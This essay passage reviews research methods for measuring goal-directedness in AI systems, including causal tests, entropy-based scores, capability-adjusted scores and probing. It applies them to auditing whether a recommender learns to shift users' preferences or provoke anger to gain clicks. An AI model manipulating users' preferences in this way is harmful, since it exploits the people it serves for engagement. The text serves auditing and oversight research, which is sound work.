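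| Posts shown with the fixed model | Calm | Calm |
| Prediction from a model refitted to the logs | 30 | 20 |
| Posts shown with the refitted model | Angry | Calm |

With the refitted model, the recommender's policy depends on how easily posts change people, even though the company never rewards it for a real click. People's reactions shape the click model, which in turn shapes the policy. Both versions fit the original diagram, so it can't show which one is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust this kind of diagram only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

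The interpretation of this dependence as goal-directed influence on the user goes a little too far. A refitted ranker may only be responding to tastes that earlier videos created, as with the bread videos. The angry posts are different because the model credits each batch with clicks that came from the batch's own effect on the reader.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this partly to changes in the categories of content in users' feeds. However, the campaign rather than the recommender first changed users' behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show a recommender benefiting from its own influence.

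### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' method gives a yes or no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses.

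The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that reaches this level but is otherwise as random as possible. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the real system. For one decision with n options, the score is

MEG = max over p of E[log p(choice) − log(1/n)]

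where p is one of the as-random-as-possible policies and E is the average over the choices the system actually makes. For several decisions, the terms inside the average add up. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives an 80% chance to the side with the cheese, and its average log probability is

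0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Now take a ranker that chooses between two items and picks the more engaging one 90% of the time. If the better item always leads by the same margin, the calculation is

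0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368

or about 0.37 nats, just over half the maximum. The utility can keep rising with engagement, so a maximiser is as easy to score as a regulator. An auditor who suspected a target of ten minutes could use a utility that falls with distance from ten minutes, then see which hypothesis predicts better.

Scores from different problems aren't directly comparable. A ranker that chooses one post from 500 could score up to ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. Scores also depend on how difficult the goal is. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues gave the best policy a score of 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when it covered three squares. More policies do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. Similarly, if a feed engages someone who watches almost anything, that is little evidence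 that it was built to engage them.

The score also doesn't show whether a system promotes an outcome or works against it. A ranker that picks the more engaging item only 10% of the time scores the same 0.37 as one that picks it 90% of the time. A heating thermostat rewired to an air conditioner could keep a perfect score for holding the room near 20 degrees, because it would reliably take the worse of its two options. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident. They suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, which would be wise when auditing feeds.

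### Raising clicks or shifting preferences

MacDermott and colleagues note that someone might suspect that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. Their method can search many utility functions of a variable for the one that best predicts the system's behavior, but the auditor must first define the variable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests measuring the distance between a person's expected preferences under the recommender and under a baseline policy. If someone would choose political videos 35% of the time after a year with the recommender and 20% after a year with the baseline, the shift could be measured as 15 percentage points.

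Suppose the auditor knows which item in each pair would get more clicks and which would shift the user's preferences more. The ranker ignores the effect on preferences and, 90% of the time, picks the item that would get more clicks. The scores, in nats, depend on how often the same item would do both.

| Pairs where one item leads on both | Score for "raises clicks" | Choices that shift preferences more | Score for "shifts preferences" |
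|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 | 82% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.22 |

In the first row, a ranker that ignores preferences gets a fairly high score for shifting them, because clicks and preference shifts usually occur together. In the last row, it gets the same score for avoiding shifts. The auditor would learn most from pairs where the two hypotheses predict different choices, just as a decoy shows whether a torpedo steers by a ship's noise or its hull.

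A perfect score for shifting preferences doesn't prove that a recommender manipulates them. The recommender in the first toy model of opinions manipulates nobody, yet the hypothesis that it drives opinions outwards predicts every choice it makes, for a score of 0.69. Intervening on how opinions respond would show that it isn't manipulating anyone, because its policy wouldn't change.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which they observe the system. They suggest combining it with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, to separate true goals from ones that correlate with them, but leave this to future work. For a recommender, the combined test would be to stop shifts in users' preferences from bringing in clicks and then retrain the policy. If the original policy shifted preferences to get clicks, the retrained one should no longer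 favour the items that cause those shifts.

The auditor would also need to run other policies on the same users, since records of past choices aren't enough to compute the score. Automated accounts couldn't replace those users, because the accounts' tastes never change and the measure is always zero for an outcome the system can't affect.

### Allowing for what a system can do

A low score may mean that a system lacks ability, not that it lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare performance with what the system's capabilities allow:

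goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best with its capabilities − random)

They asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. To estimate each model's capability, they first had it measure a single block as its only task, and then simulated the towers it could have built with that accuracy. Most of the models tested, in spring 2025, did worse than their estimated capability on at least some tasks, often because the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

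Suppose random posts hold people for 4 minutes, a feed holds them for 8, and the best use of the feed's forecasts would hold them for 9. The feed's goal-directedness towards viewing time is (8 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.8. A feed with perfect knowledge might hold people for 20 minutes, but that doesn't affect the score, which is sensible for systems whose users ignore most of what they see. Rules such as X's limit on repeated posts by one author could explain why the score is below 1. A feed that held people for only a minute would score −0.6, so the formula also distinguishes feeds that increase viewing time from those that reduce it.

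It is much harder to use for preference shifts. The company would need to know how far the recommender could change people's tastes if it did nothing else, and the company can't find that out on real users without harming them.

Another approach is to look inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on navigating small mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, but a key that opened nothing distracted it. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Small classifiers, called probes, trained on the model's internal activity recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. Such a map can help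 distinguish a model that misjudges where the goal is from one that isn't heading there.

Engineers could probe a recommender for forecasts of how its users' tastes will change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can recover a model of the environment from the choices of an agent that reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The guarantee doesn't hold for goals that an agent must reach right after its first action, so a ranker that predicts the next click very well needn't contain any model of how posts change people.

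### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and different models can fit equally well.

One of their objections is about how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be after that piece or any cheese, and it may mean to eat it now or later. Similarly, a feed could favour more viewing, more viewing this evening, or more viewing by people who see advertisements. An auditor could test some of these alternatives, for instance by checking whether the feed works differently for subscribers who pay to avoid advertisements. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but an auditor can ignore those that would not affect how the feed treats people.

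Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the result depends on how the researcher sets up the model. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on what the model includes. The researchers who designed the measures concede much of this. Kenton and colleagues say that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness gets a perfect goal-directedness score for producing its own actions, which would include a feed that sorted posts alphabetically.

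Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes where the system ends, what counts as its goal and what counts as adapting. In one of their examples, a broken thermostat always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, and an observer could describe doing so as its goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that this view would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system.

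A better reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but two police officers standing at the roadside should measure the same speed. Once auditors agree on the options, the outcome and the period, it is a fact about the ranker that it picks the more engaging item 90% of the time. The hypothesis that the ranker raises clicks could have failed the test. The purpose of an audit also narrows the choice of frame considerably, although Abel and colleagues call that choice arbitrary. For example, someone worried about preference manipulation has to include users' later preferences among the variables.

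Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They are more doubtful about finding goals inside a system. In one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. This result is a good reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights. Recommenders are an easier case because engineers write down the reward or the scoring formula, but Levine notes that agents trained on a reward often don't pursue it in conditions unlike those in training.

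The objection about other agents is the most serious for recommenders. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that can both smell some cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods that treat everything outside one agent as a fixed environment can't represent this, and methods from game theory quickly require too much computation.

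Users are agents of this kind. A listener might enjoy a song by a new artist but skip it because they expect the app to fill the next hour with similar songs. If they trusted the app not to do that, they would listen to the end. Which of two songs is "more engaging" then depends on the recommender's policy, so the auditor can't determine this in advance. The auditor could measure the ranker against users' current habits, but would have to repeat the measurement once users learned how a new version behaves.

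Even with a carefully chosen frame, an auditor can't always identify a system's goal from its behaviour, because, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A recommender that shows angry posts might be pursuing clicks today with accurate forecasts, or return visits with a mistaken forecast that anger brings people back. If the company corrected that forecast, the recommender would stop showing angry posts only if it was pursuing return visits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well anyone could predict such a system in a new setting from its past behaviour alone.
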